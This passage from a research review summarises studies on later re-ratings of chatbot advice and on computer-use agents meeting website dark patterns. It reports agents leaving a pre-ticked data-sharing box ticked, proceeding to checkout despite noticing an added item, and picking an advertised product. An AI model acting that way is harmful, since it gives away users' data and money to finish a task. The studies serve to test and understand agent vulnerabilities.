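| Rating | Rose | Fell | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Most changes were for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant. Five independent comparisons have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one *p*-value this low even if nothing has changed. First ratings near the top of the scale also have more room to fall than to rise.

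The interviews help explain some of the changes. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that it was no longer in force. She had acted on her own judgement but had been misinformed, and calm reflection that day would not have revealed the error. Later ratings therefore combine new information with second thoughts, and both would be useful in training. Gebreegziabher and colleagues have not yet used the ratings to train a model. They also don't assume that the later rating is correct, which seems right, since a person may rate good advice poorly after an unlucky outcome.

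### How computer-use agents respond to dark patterns

Agents that operate websites for people face the same misleading buttons as their users. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added dark patterns to 55 real websites and gave five agents and 29 people ordinary tasks, such as ordering a pizza. The participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, and most believed the dark patterns were part of the original websites.

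The table shows how often people and agents avoided the dark patterns. Three of the agents used both the page's code and screenshots, and two used only screenshots.

| Dark pattern | People | Agents with page code | Agents with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
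| Disguised advert | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| All nine types tested | 67.5% | 64–68% | 62–64% |

Guo and colleagues found no detectable overall difference between people and agents, but the two sometimes made different errors. Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see, and agents with access to the page's code could find it more easily. The same agents did worse on some disguised adverts, apparently because their software had separated a button from the word "Advertisement" above it. An agent's vulnerability can therefore come from how its developers present the page to it.

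*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports that dark patterns succeeded against agents in 55–79% of tasks and against people in 31–33%. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the artificial websites, the agents never took the unwanted action. However, the researchers had made the designs on those sites more difficult based on an agent's attempts, which may have biased that part of the comparison against agents. The gap was still large on copies of real websites.

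Cuvin and colleagues also found that dark patterns worked on the smallest version of one model 38.5% of the time and on the largest 73.7% of the time. But the smallest version completed only 11.7% of its tasks, so it may often have failed before a dark pattern could affect it. Giving another model more room to reason raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, although a third model did not show this rise. In one task, the model that reasoned for longer closed a pop-up urging it to buy a particular air fryer, but later treated the advert as a possible sign of a good product and chose it. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

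Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents and 22 people on 16 types of dark pattern to see why they fail. Both groups had trouble with preselected options, trick questions and hidden information. People skimmed the page or did what they usually do on similar sites, while agents tended to put finishing the task first. Two agents noticed a pre-ticked box to share the user's information and left it ticked. When a website secretly added an extra item to the basket, 70% of people avoided the trap, while one agent noted the duplicate and went to the checkout anyway. These explanations for the failures come partly from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused their actions.

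When people supervised an agent by watching a recording of it, and could object to its actions, they avoided 10 of the 16 dark patterns more often than when they worked alone, and 2 less often. Several people looked only at the item the agent had chosen and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page.

An agent can fall for dark patterns without having learned to do so from human clicks. For example, any agent that takes the shortest route to finishing a task will leave a pre-ticked box ticked, even if its training data contained no shopping. To test whether recorded clicks are responsible, researchers could train two otherwise identical agents, one on ordinary recordings and the other on the same recordings with the clicks corrected wherever people were misled. If the first agent fell for more dark patterns on websites that neither had seen, the recorded lapses would be the likely cause.
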